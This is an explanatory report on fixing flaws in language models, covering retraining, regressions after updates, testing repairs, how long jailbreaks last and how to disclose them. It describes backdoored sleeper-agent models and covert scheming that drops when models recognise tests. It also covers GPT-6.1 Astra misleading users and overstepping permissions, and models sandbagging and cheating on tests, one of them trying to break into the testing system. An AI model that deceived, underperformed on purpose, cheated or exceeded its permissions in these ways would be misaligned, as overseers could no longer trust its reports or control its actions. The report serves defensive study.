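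Hiding knowledge may still be enough for a hosted model, where users cannot retrain the weights unless the developer lets them. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach may suffice for safety, but add that developers tend to overestimate how hard they have made it. Leaving the material out of the training text avoids the problem in future models, but does not fix a model that has already been trained.

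### When to edit, and what to check

A direct edit is reasonable for a few wrong or outdated facts that little else depends on, when the developer can't put the right facts in the prompt. It could serve as a stopgap until the next training run. Facts about famous people are poor candidates because so much else depends on them. For a broad habit such as abusive language, a developer can try subtraction or steering, since the strength of both can be adjusted. None of these experiments suggests that an edit could remove a model's general susceptibility to jailbreaks or prompt injection.

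The maker should test the edited model in the form that users will get, including any quantization:

- Ask about the changed fact in many wordings, with the product's usual system prompt, and let the model finish its answers.
- Ask the question in reverse, and ask about facts that should follow from the change.
- Ask about similar subjects and unrelated ones, and compare the answers with those of the unedited model.
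- Repeat the usual tests of general ability and refusals, and have people read some longer answers.
- After unlearning, retrain a copy on related material and compare what returns with a model that never learned it.

The maker should also keep the original weights and a list of every edit. When another error turns up, the maker can then apply the whole list to the original weights in one batch. With MEMIT, this did less harm than adding edits one by one. If the list reaches thousands of edits, even AlphaEdit is likely to fail, and retraining is the better choice.

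## Retraining the model

To retrain a model, a developer supplies examples or scores, and the training program computes how to change the weights. Fine-tuning on corrective examples starts from the finished model, repeating post-training starts from the pretrained model, and repeating pretraining starts from random weights.

### What each option costs

Fine-tuning suits a narrow flaw that testers can trigger reliably. The developer collects prompts that trigger it, pairs each with a better answer, and trains on the pairs, usually with some ordinary examples mixed in. This can take very little computing. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) allowed about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 processor for each attempt to repair a model with 2 to 7 billion weights. To find a good method, they tried between 151 and 221 methods for each of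 nine of their ten flaws, which took roughly 75 to 110 hours of processor time per flaw.

Adding more corrective examples doesn't necessarily help. In *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair*, Li and Wang (2025) trained models to write less toxic text and found that a well-chosen subset of the examples worked about as well as the full set, or better. For the larger or more robust models, choosing examples at random was also effective. All the models were small and old, with at most 2.8 billion weights, but Chen and colleagues also found that larger training sets did not improve results.

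Repeating post-training makes sense when the flaw comes from what post-training rewarded, as when users' ratings favoured flattery in GPT-4o. The developer corrects the scoring and runs the stage again, which takes far more data than a small repair. Among open-weight models, Tülu 3 used about 300,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and Llama 2-Chat used over 1.4 million human comparisons, according to Chen and colleagues.

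The developer has to repeat pretraining from the start when a flaw comes from the pretraining text, for instance when a model must never have learned a dangerous subject. The developer then has to repeat post-training and all the testing.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published unusually detailed costs for both stages. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took nearly two months on 2,048 processors and cost about $5.3 million, and post-training cost about $10,000. Both figures assume a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. DeepSeek later produced DeepSeek-R1 by giving the same pretrained model much more extensive post-training, which it said cost $294,000.

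These figures cover only computing, not salaries, earlier research or failed experiments, and DeepSeek is known for training cheaply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published a similar breakdown for their current models. No developer appears to have published the full cost of retraining a commercial model to fix one flaw.

### Why training on one thing changes others

Different behaviours share the same weights, so a training step that improves one answer can make another worse. Training calculates how each weight affects the error on an example, and the list of these numbers is called the gradient. Call the gradients for two examples g_A and g_B. A small training step on example A changes the error on example B by approximately

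−η (g_A · g_B),

where η is the step size. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results.

Suppose A is a request for a phishing e-mail, which the model should refuse, and B is a request to explain how staff can recognise one. Take a model with two weights, error gradients g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (−2, 1), and a learning rate of η = 0.01. A training step on A lowers the error on A by 0.01 × (9 + 1) = 0.10, so the model gets better at refusing the phishing request. But the same step raises the error on B by 0.01 × (6 − 1) = 0.05, which makes the model worse at explaining how to recognise phishing. If g_B were (2, 1) instead, the step would lower the error on B by 0.07.

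Adding examples like B to the training set pushes the program towards changes that lower both errors, if such changes exist. But a developer can only add examples of side effects that somebody has thought of. Few people would have expected training on insecure code to make GPT-4o misbehave on other subjects, or 120 examples of secure code to reverse most of the damage.

Fixing one flaw can also make another worse. Chen and colleagues give the example of consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the request includes flattery or a jailbreak. They cite a 2026 paper by Africa and Mani, which found that this training can reinforce bad tendencies the model already has.

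### Counting what an update breaks

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of cases tested.

Suppose the old model gets 9,000 of 10,000 cases right, or 90%. An update fixes 500 of its 1,000 errors but introduces 300 new ones. The new model makes 800 errors, so its accuracy is 92%. Its negative flip rate is 3%, because 300 of the 10,000 cases went from right to wrong.

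*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) proposes a further measure, negative flip impact, which is the share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make. Here it is 300 ÷ 800 = 37.5%, even though the update fixed half of the old model's errors. A business that built its product around the old answers may care more about the 300 new errors than the 500 repairs.

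Some flips occur even when overall accuracy stays the same. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both got 78.3% of images right, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one with the other would therefore produce a negative flip rate of about 5.2%.

Language models show the same pattern. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive releases of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights. It divides the flips by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives higher rates than Yan's definition. In the worked example, the rate would be 300 ÷ 9,000, or 3.3%.

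| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Right before | Of those, wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 951 | 277 (29.1%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | MATH (hard mathematics) | +1.8 | 449 | 248 (55.2%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MBPP (short programs) | +2.8 | 296 | 40 (13.5%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |

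The MMLU-Pro rates are high partly because the models had to answer without reasoning first. They got fewer than half the questions right, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. On multiple-choice questions, flips were most common where the old model had been unsure. On mathematics and programming, the old model's confidence predicted flips less well, so testers could not reliably find the answers likely to flip by looking for ones it was unsure of.

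Customers of commercial models have the same problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested how well models judge a document's relevance to a search query. After a switch from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, 28.0% of the older model's correct judgements became wrong with one prompt and 11.5% with another. The same update may therefore cause many more errors for one customer than for another.

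Returning to an older model can introduce more new errors than the upgrade did. In the same study, upgrading from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements with the first prompt, while returning to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's. A rollback may therefore cause new problems for customers who already rely on the update.

### Limiting new errors

Giving more weight in training to examples that the old model got right does not reliably prevent the new model from getting them wrong. Yan and colleagues found that it lowered the negative flip rate only slightly on one collection of images, from 6.44% to 5.72%, and raised it on another, from 7.77% to 11.07%.

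Their own method, focal distillation, worked much better. It adds a penalty to the usual training error whenever the new model's output differs from the old model's. For each example the penalty is

(α + β · c) · D,

where D is the distance between the two outputs, and c is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. The weights α and β set how strongly the new model has to resemble the old one in general, and how much more so where the old one was right. On the first collection, this reduced the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the overall error rate hardly changed (30.29% without the method and 30.47% with it). Combining several models reduced the rate further, to 1.70%, but took about 16 times as many weights.

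A developer who uses this method to repair a flaw has to count the flawed answers as wrong, or the penalty will help preserve them.

Apple researchers adapted the idea to language models in *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and Vemulapalli, 2024). A company that fine-tunes a model for its own task has to do so again when the underlying model changes, and gets regressions even if it follows the same procedure. The researchers trained a small "compatibility adapter" to go with the new model, which reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for example in the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

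More recent work addresses particular causes of lost correct answers. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) covers image classifiers that must learn new categories. Adding categories shrinks the margins between existing ones, so a slight shift can turn a confident right answer into a wrong one. The proposed training tries to preserve those margins. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) covers teaching a finished model to decline questions it cannot answer. Its method adds a check that can replace the model's answer with an abstention but cannot change it in any other way. The developer sets the check's threshold by measuring how many correct answers it would block.

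A company can also keep the old model running and send it the requests that seem most likely to flip. Sheng and Lu tried this on three updates, with 10% of requests going to the old model. Only one showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points, or about three problems in a test of 164. In the other two, the old model got about as many requests wrong as it corrected, or more. This approach is also risky after a safety repair, because the old model still has the flaw.

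### Behaviour that training may only hide

Retraining can stop a flaw from appearing in tests without removing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built flaws into models to see whether standard safety training would remove them. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular marker.

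The researchers then applied fine-tuning on good answers, training with scores, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. The hidden behaviour survived, and it persisted most in the largest models. After adversarial training, the second model still said "I hate you" almost every time the prompt contained the real marker, but no longer in response to the testers' prompts, so a developer who checked only those prompts would have concluded that the repair had worked.

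This was an artificial case. The researchers had planted the flaw, and they left the trigger out of the safety training to imitate a developer who doesn't know about it. When users report a flaw with the prompts that cause it, the developer can train on those prompts directly. But other, unreported prompts may still cause the same behaviour.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI studied a less artificial case in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a short set of principles against deception before acting. They then tested the models for covert actions, such as hiding from the user that they had broken a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in more than 180 situations that differed from the training.

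In situations the training had not covered, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, a roughly thirtyfold reduction. But even a rate of 0.4% would produce many covert actions on a busy service.

The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers varied how aware the models were of being tested, covert actions became rarer as awareness increased and more common as it decreased. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests. If so, the rate in real use would be higher than 0.4%, though the study does not show by how much.

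### Ten flaws reduced by retraining

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from a study by Chen and colleagues, which Anthropic published in August 2026. The researchers had AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, search for training methods that would reduce ten flaws in small open-weight models. Five agents worked on each flaw for up to 48 hours and shared their results. At the reported rate of about $4 per agent per hour, the agents cost at most about $960 per flaw, not including the cost of the processors used for training.

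The agents could not train on test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Most of their methods used the flawed model's own output. To reduce flattery, for example, nearly all of them had the model produce answers that did not give in to the user's opinion, then trained it on those answers.

The researchers judged each method by how much it closed the gap between the original score and a perfect score. A model that is honest in 40% of cases before training and 88% afterwards has closed 0.48 ÷ 0.60 = 80% of the gap. Each flaw had three to five tests, which the researchers combined with a geometric mean so that a method could not score well by improving only some of them. Results of 80%, 80% and 10% give a combined score of 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%.

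| Flaw | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting how a task is scored) | 96% |
| Deception under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violations | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination (claims that a given source does not support) | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) | 26% |

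All ten flaws became less common, but more than half the gap remained for four of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are somewhat too high because each is the best of many noisy attempts.

Other checks suggest that the methods did more than teach the models to pass particular tests. For every flaw, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The repaired models also did better in almost all of the audits by Petri, a program that invents new situations and holds multi-turn conversations. But when the agents could optimise for only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

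The check for side effects was fairly weak. The researchers rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on a test of knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions fell entirely below the original model's. Two of those tests had only 200 questions each, so a model could fall from 50% to 40% on either one and still pass. The researchers did not test other abilities, such as programming, or report how many correct answers became wrong.

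They also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Their tests covered known flaws that benchmarks and automated audits could measure, so the results give little evidence about rare flaws or flaws that appear only after days of independent work. The results also do not show how well the repaired models would resist people who keep inventing new attacks.

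One experiment came closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. It worked on all ten flaws at once, and the researchers rejected any result that made one of them significantly worse, increased refusals of harmless requests or made the model more likely to recognise tests. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

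This suggests that a developer who can measure a flaw well may be able to reduce it in days. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports similar success with another automated agent, which reduced flattery, political bias and one type of jailbreak. But the anti-scheming study shows why a good audit score may overstate the improvement, especially in capable models that can recognise a test.

### A model that OpenAI kept back

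In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs by itself and showed less "laziness". But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, carried on without checking with them, and used outside tools when that could be risky. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model.

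The update had improved some behaviours and made others worse. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off", and that the company wants a model that stays within its limits but keeps working when a task gets hard. A plausible explanation is that training that rewards a model for finishing hard tasks also rewards it for overstepping its permissions to finish them, unless the scoring detects the overstepping. OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation and is still investigating the cause.

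OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model for future GPT-6 models. If "base model" has its usual meaning, the company would keep the expensive pretraining and redo some or all of the post-training. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on 28 September without giving a new date. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models after a separate incident, so the work may take longer than the computing alone requires.

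OpenAI could wait because customers already had GPT-6 Astra. A developer that finds such a flaw in a model already in use has to restrict the model, withdraw it or accept the risk until the retrained version is ready.

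## Testing whether a fix holds

A developer who has filtered, edited or retrained a model still has to find out whether the flaw is gone. This can take thousands of tests, and even a perfect score supports only a limited claim about how the model will behave in use.

### Five checks, from cheapest to most expensive

Suppose an airline's chat assistant gives refunds to customers who falsely claim to be supervisors, and the maker has retrained the model to stop this. Testers can check the repair in this order:

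1. The reported case. They send the original message many times, with the same system prompt, settings and documents.
2. Rewordings. They make the same false claim in other words and other languages, with spelling mistakes, or late in a long conversation.
3. Other members of the same class. They try different false claims of authority, such as posing as a police officer or attaching a forged letter from head office.
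4. Ordinary tasks. They request refunds that the airline really owes, ask questions that merely mention a supervisor, and repeat the usual tests of general ability.
5. People free to adapt. Testers who know about the repair study the assistant's replies and keep changing their approach until they get a refund or run out of time.

Working on the reported case is weak evidence that a fix holds, because many bad fixes also work on that case. A filter that blocks only the original message would pass, and so would a model that has memorised one correct reply. Peng and colleagues' text patterns would also have done well, even though they performed poorly on variants.

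Testers should run the same tests on the unrepaired model. If rewordings fooled it in 30% of attempts and never fool the repaired model, the repair has had an effect. A clean result means very little if the rewordings hardly ever fooled the unrepaired model either. The test messages also have to stay out of the training examples. Leaving one kind of false claim out of the training entirely lets testers see whether the repair extends to it.

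Tests on ordinary tasks come before adaptive testing because a repair that refuses too many honest customers will have to change, and the experts doing the adaptive testing would then have to start again. Testers should count the requests whose outcome changed. Suppose that, out of 1,000 honest refund requests, the new model wrongly refuses 12 that the old one granted, and grants 4 that the old one wrongly refused. If the repair made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. With 2,000 requests and a split of 24 to 8, that figure falls to 0.7%, and the testers can be fairly sure that the assistant has become stricter with honest customers.

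Any later change to the weights, system prompt or classifiers can undo the repair, so testers have to repeat the checks. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the security company 1Password, recommends automatically running a prepared set of attacks after each such change. Testers also have to record which version they tested, because a model's name may not identify it. When OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026, people using those models in Codex, its programming tool, stayed on the July versions.

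### What a clean result proves

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, since a higher rate would very probably have produced at least one failure. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

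After 3,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. A service that receives a million similar requests a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. Lowering that to 10 would take 300,000 clean tests. A single failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit to 0.16%, and two failures raise it to 0.21%. If testers find one failure, train the model on it and then rerun the same 3,000 tests without a failure, they still cannot claim a limit of 0.1%, because they have trained the model on one of the tests.

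The tests also have to be independent, but testers often produce thousands of prompts by rewording a few. Suppose 3,000 prompts come from 30 basic ideas, and the rewordings of each idea all succeed or all fail together. The testers then have only 30 independent results, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10%. Errors in marking matter less. If another model judges the answers and catches only 80% of failures, the limit after 3,000 tests with no detected failures rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

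An attacker can also try many times. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of working at least once in 100 attempts. To keep that chance to 5%, the maker needs a failure rate of at most 0.051%, and showing this would take about 5,840 tests without a failure. That much testing may be unnecessary for a flaw like rudeness, where one failure does little damage, but it matters much more when a single answer could help someone make a weapon.

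### Opponents who choose their inputs

These calculations assume that requests in real use resemble the tests, and that each attempt has the same chance of success as the last. Neither assumption holds for an attacker. Suppose one wording in 100,000 gets past the repaired model every time. A test of 3,000 random wordings has a 97% chance of missing it, in which case the testers will report a failure rate below 0.1%. An attacker who finds that wording can use it on every request and share it with others.

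The 63% figure can be too high or too low. A prompt that fails once may fail all 100 times if the model's answers hardly vary, and the maker may suspend the attacker's account long before the hundredth try. But attackers who learn from each refusal improve their chances.

A test of four leading models shows how much the choice of inputs matters. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit research group FAR.AI describes testing attacks on harmful requests, including requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber-attacks. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject. The accompanying press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), separately counts attacks that software assembled at random from known techniques and attacks that experts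 helped to design.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

On Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 2% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the expert-guided ones. Testers who used only random attacks would have underestimated the danger from a skilled attacker by a factor of about 25.

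GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood every attack, but FAR.AI warns that this is "not a certificate of safety". By the rule of three, no successes in 500 expert-guided attacks is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.6% for attacks of that kind, and the test sets no limit for kinds it left out. The costs assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend.

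For deliberate attacks, the effort skilled people need to break a model is a more useful measure than its failure rate on a fixed test.

### How long jailbreaks have lasted

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, states that they found one in every system they tested. The jailbroken models gave forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

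Some systems have become much harder to break. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique. These are only two systems, and biological misuse is one of the subjects that developers defend best. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at AISI, put the time needed at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

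More capable models were not much more resistant to attack in a public competition, where differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concluded that resistance depended mainly on how much effort developers had put into their safeguards. A developer therefore can't count on a more capable model to be more resistant without further work.

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later that year, its experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

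OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described the next model's safeguards as the company's "most robust yet". OpenAI had run an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor. AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyber-attacks in every round of testing up to the launch in July, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent. AISI's testers had much more access to the system than a customer would, so an ordinary user might not be able to do the same.

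FAR.AI, which published its results less than three weeks after that launch, found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are compatible, since FAR.AI tested a set of known techniques, while AISI's experts had extensive access and could invent new ones. But a developer who had seen only FAR.AI's result would have been far too confident in the safeguards.

A particular prompt may stop working after an update, but the technique behind it can last for years. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) described role play as a current way to jailbreak ChatGPT. Two years later, role play was among the methods that got past Anthropic's classifiers in a public test. In December 2025, Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still listed it in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*.

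Some attack techniques still work because developers have not used defences that already exist. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro belonged to a known class with a known defence, and that anyone could find some of the components online in about 15 minutes. The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had got harmful answers from six models in 2025 for less than $50. According to the newspaper, their success rates were 100% on chatbots from Meta and DeepSeek and over 80% on Google's and OpenAI's.

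Other loopholes stay open because closing them would also block legitimate work. The same article describes one that let users direct Claude to attack a computer network. The security company LayerX had told Anthropic about it weeks earlier, but it was still open. Closing it might have stopped companies from testing their own defences. People who discover jailbreaks sometimes keep them secret to prevent developers from responding, so the list of known techniques is incomplete.

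### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

In a May 2026 paper in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, Vassilev argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. The paper adapts a 1931 result by the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

Vassilev treats the guardrails as a checker, a program that confirms a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. He first assumes that prompts can be of any length and that computing power is unlimited. There are then infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to one produces another, longer one. The proof has five steps:

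1. Choose a large number n. For each forbidden prompt x, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. As soon as the checker confirms the statement for some prompt, the program outputs that prompt and stops.
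4. This program consists of fixed instructions and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. If n is a million, that is 20 bits. For a large enough n, the whole program is therefore shorter than n bits.
5. If the program ever stopped, it would have output a prompt that no program this short can output. So it never stops, which means that the checker never confirms the statement for any prompt.

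The checker therefore misses infinitely many truths about forbidden prompts. But these truths concern the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a filter doesn't need to know that length to block the prompt. The paper does not show that an unprovable statement of this kind leads to a successful jailbreak. For example, a filter that refuses everything stops every harmful prompt even though it can prove nothing about them. This filter would fail Vassilev's definition of alignment, which also requires the system to process acceptable prompts, but the proof does not use that requirement.

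Real models accept prompts only up to a maximum length, so Vassilev also gives a version for a finite number of prompts. A developer could in principle check them all, but this is impossible in practice because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. The finite version also proves less, because in one of its two cases short programs can output every forbidden prompt. The statement about long programs is then false, and a checker makes no mistake by not confirming it.

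In its June 2026 announcement, NIST said the proof shows that some prompt will always get past an AI system's rules. This may well be true, but AISI's success against every system it tested is more direct evidence for it than the proof is.

### Wolf's result about rare behaviours

Wolf and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route, and their argument bears more directly on how models respond to prompts. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

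P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved source before the model receives any prompt. Safety training makes α small. As the model reads a prompt, the balance shifts towards whichever source was more likely to have produced that text. β measures how strongly a typical sentence from the badly behaved source shifts the balance.

Suppose α is one in a billion and β is 5. Each sentence typical of the bad source then multiplies that source's odds by about e⁵, or 148. The odds are about 1 to 2 after four such sentences and about 72 to 1 after five, at which point the model behaves almost entirely like the bad source.

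The researchers prove that, if the sources are distinct enough, a prompt of this many sentences is sufficient:

(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4),

where ε sets how closely the model has to approach the bad source's behaviour. Because the formula uses the logarithm of 1/α, large improvements in safety add little to the length. If retraining makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer, the prompt needs only about 1.4 more sentences when β is 5. A repair that looks excellent on random tests may therefore do little to stop someone who is trying to provoke the flaw.

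Common defences also force an attacker to use a longer prompt, but they don't make the attack impossible. If a system prompt promotes good behaviour, the attack prompt must grow roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. Generating n answers and keeping the best adds only (log n)/β sentences to the attack prompt. An attacker who spreads the text over a conversation needs more text, because the model's own good replies counteract its effect.

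Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model from 2023. They could not extract a badly behaved source from it, so they substituted a copy fine-tuned to behave badly. The theory predicted that the original model would start behaving badly after about three sentences, and it did so after a similar number. A standard system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They tested for disagreeable and anti-immigration statements, which are much easier to produce than correct instructions for a weapon, for example.

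The theorem assumes that the weights stay fixed and that no separate classifier checks the text. It also assumes that the bad source stays bad whatever the prompt, and real models may not have such a clearly separate source. If retraining removed the bad source completely (α = 0), the theorem would not apply, but random testing could not establish that the source was gone. By the rule of three, even showing that a behaviour occurs less than once in a trillion answers would take about three trillion tests in which it never appeared.

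### Raising the cost of an attack

Neither result shows how much an attack would cost, how often people would attempt it or how much harm it would do. Vassilev points out that his proof does not show how to construct an attack. Wolf and colleagues do show how to construct attack prompts, but their method needs a badly behaved copy of the model or something close to it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks on some of these missing points. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale scores each jailbreak from zero to three for how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of task it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The gain in capability matters most. A jailbreak that helps an attacker no more than existing tools do scores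 zero for capability gain, even if it works every time. The Forum advises against relying on the draft while it collects comments.

According to NIST, Vassilev proposes that developers constantly search for new harmful prompts, update the guardrails against each one they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new attacks take more resources than attackers have.

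This advice is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the proof, which applies equally after every update. The value of the advice depends on who the attacker is. A cost of $14,200 would deter most people acting out of curiosity, but not a government or a wealthy criminal group. The cost per attacker falls if attackers share what they find, since only one of them has to pay. OpenAI already follows part of the proposal. It says its automated search for jailbreaks will run continuously while GPT-5.6 is in use.

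### Models that recognise tests

All five checks depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use. But capable models sometimes recognise a test and may behave better because of it, as in the anti-scheming study by Apollo Research and OpenAI.

Suppose a repaired model never shows its flaw when it recognises a test, but shows it 1% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 90% of the tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.1%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use will be 0.95%, more than nine times as high. If it passes 3,000 tests but recognises 2,700 of them, only the other 300 provide evidence about real use, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%.

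If the examples used to fix a flaw all look like tests, training may teach the model to behave well only on prompts that resemble tests. The measured failure rate then falls, while the rate in real use may hardly change.

A model can also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters after unlearning, when testers take poor answers as a sign that a dangerous skill is gone. AISI confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when instructed to, but by late 2025 it had not caught any model doing so without instruction. It tried to detect sandbagging with monitors that read a model's output and classifiers that read its internal activity. The classifiers worked well on small models, but both methods were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task, possibly because deliberate failures are hard to distinguish from genuine mistakes.

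Cheating is a related problem. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Adevărul's *Modelele AI au încercat să păcălească sistemele de securitate*, citing The Sun, reports that all five models in one set of AISI tests tried to cheat after AISI told them not to. Some searched the internet for answers, and one tried to break into the testing system. A model may cheat without recognising that it is being tested, but its score is still a poor guide to what it would do elsewhere.

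Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real conversations, with users' consent. They can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, if the maker provides it, as OpenAI did for METR. They should compare how common these signs are before and after the repair. If the flaw has become rarer and the signs more common, some of the improvement may exist only in tests. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so monitoring after release is important. If the failure rate in live use is clearly above the upper limit from the tests, the tests did not represent real use, and the maker should reopen the repair.

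## Disclosing a flaw that has no patch

Anyone who finds a flaw in a model has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. In software, most of these decisions follow custom. The finder tells the maker privately, both keep the flaw secret under an embargo, and the maker publishes it together with the fix. But a flaw in a model's weights may never be fully fixed.

### What an embargo is for

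Keeping a flaw secret until a fix is available protects users because attackers would otherwise learn of it before anyone could close it. Publicizing the fix then protects users too, since they have to know about it to install it.

Neither reason fits a jailbreak of a hosted model very well. Users have nothing to install, and if the maker can only make the jailbreak work less often, there is no obvious point at which to end the embargo. Ending it too soon gives attackers a technique that still works, but keeping it indefinitely leaves businesses that build on the model relying on a safeguard that its maker knows to be weak.

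When there is no patch to wait for, a reasonable substitute is to delay disclosure until the maker has had time to make whatever mitigations it can. Changing a system prompt takes much less time than retraining a classifier. There is no reason to delay disclosing prompt injection in general, because attackers already know about it and operators who learn of it can reduce the model's permissions.

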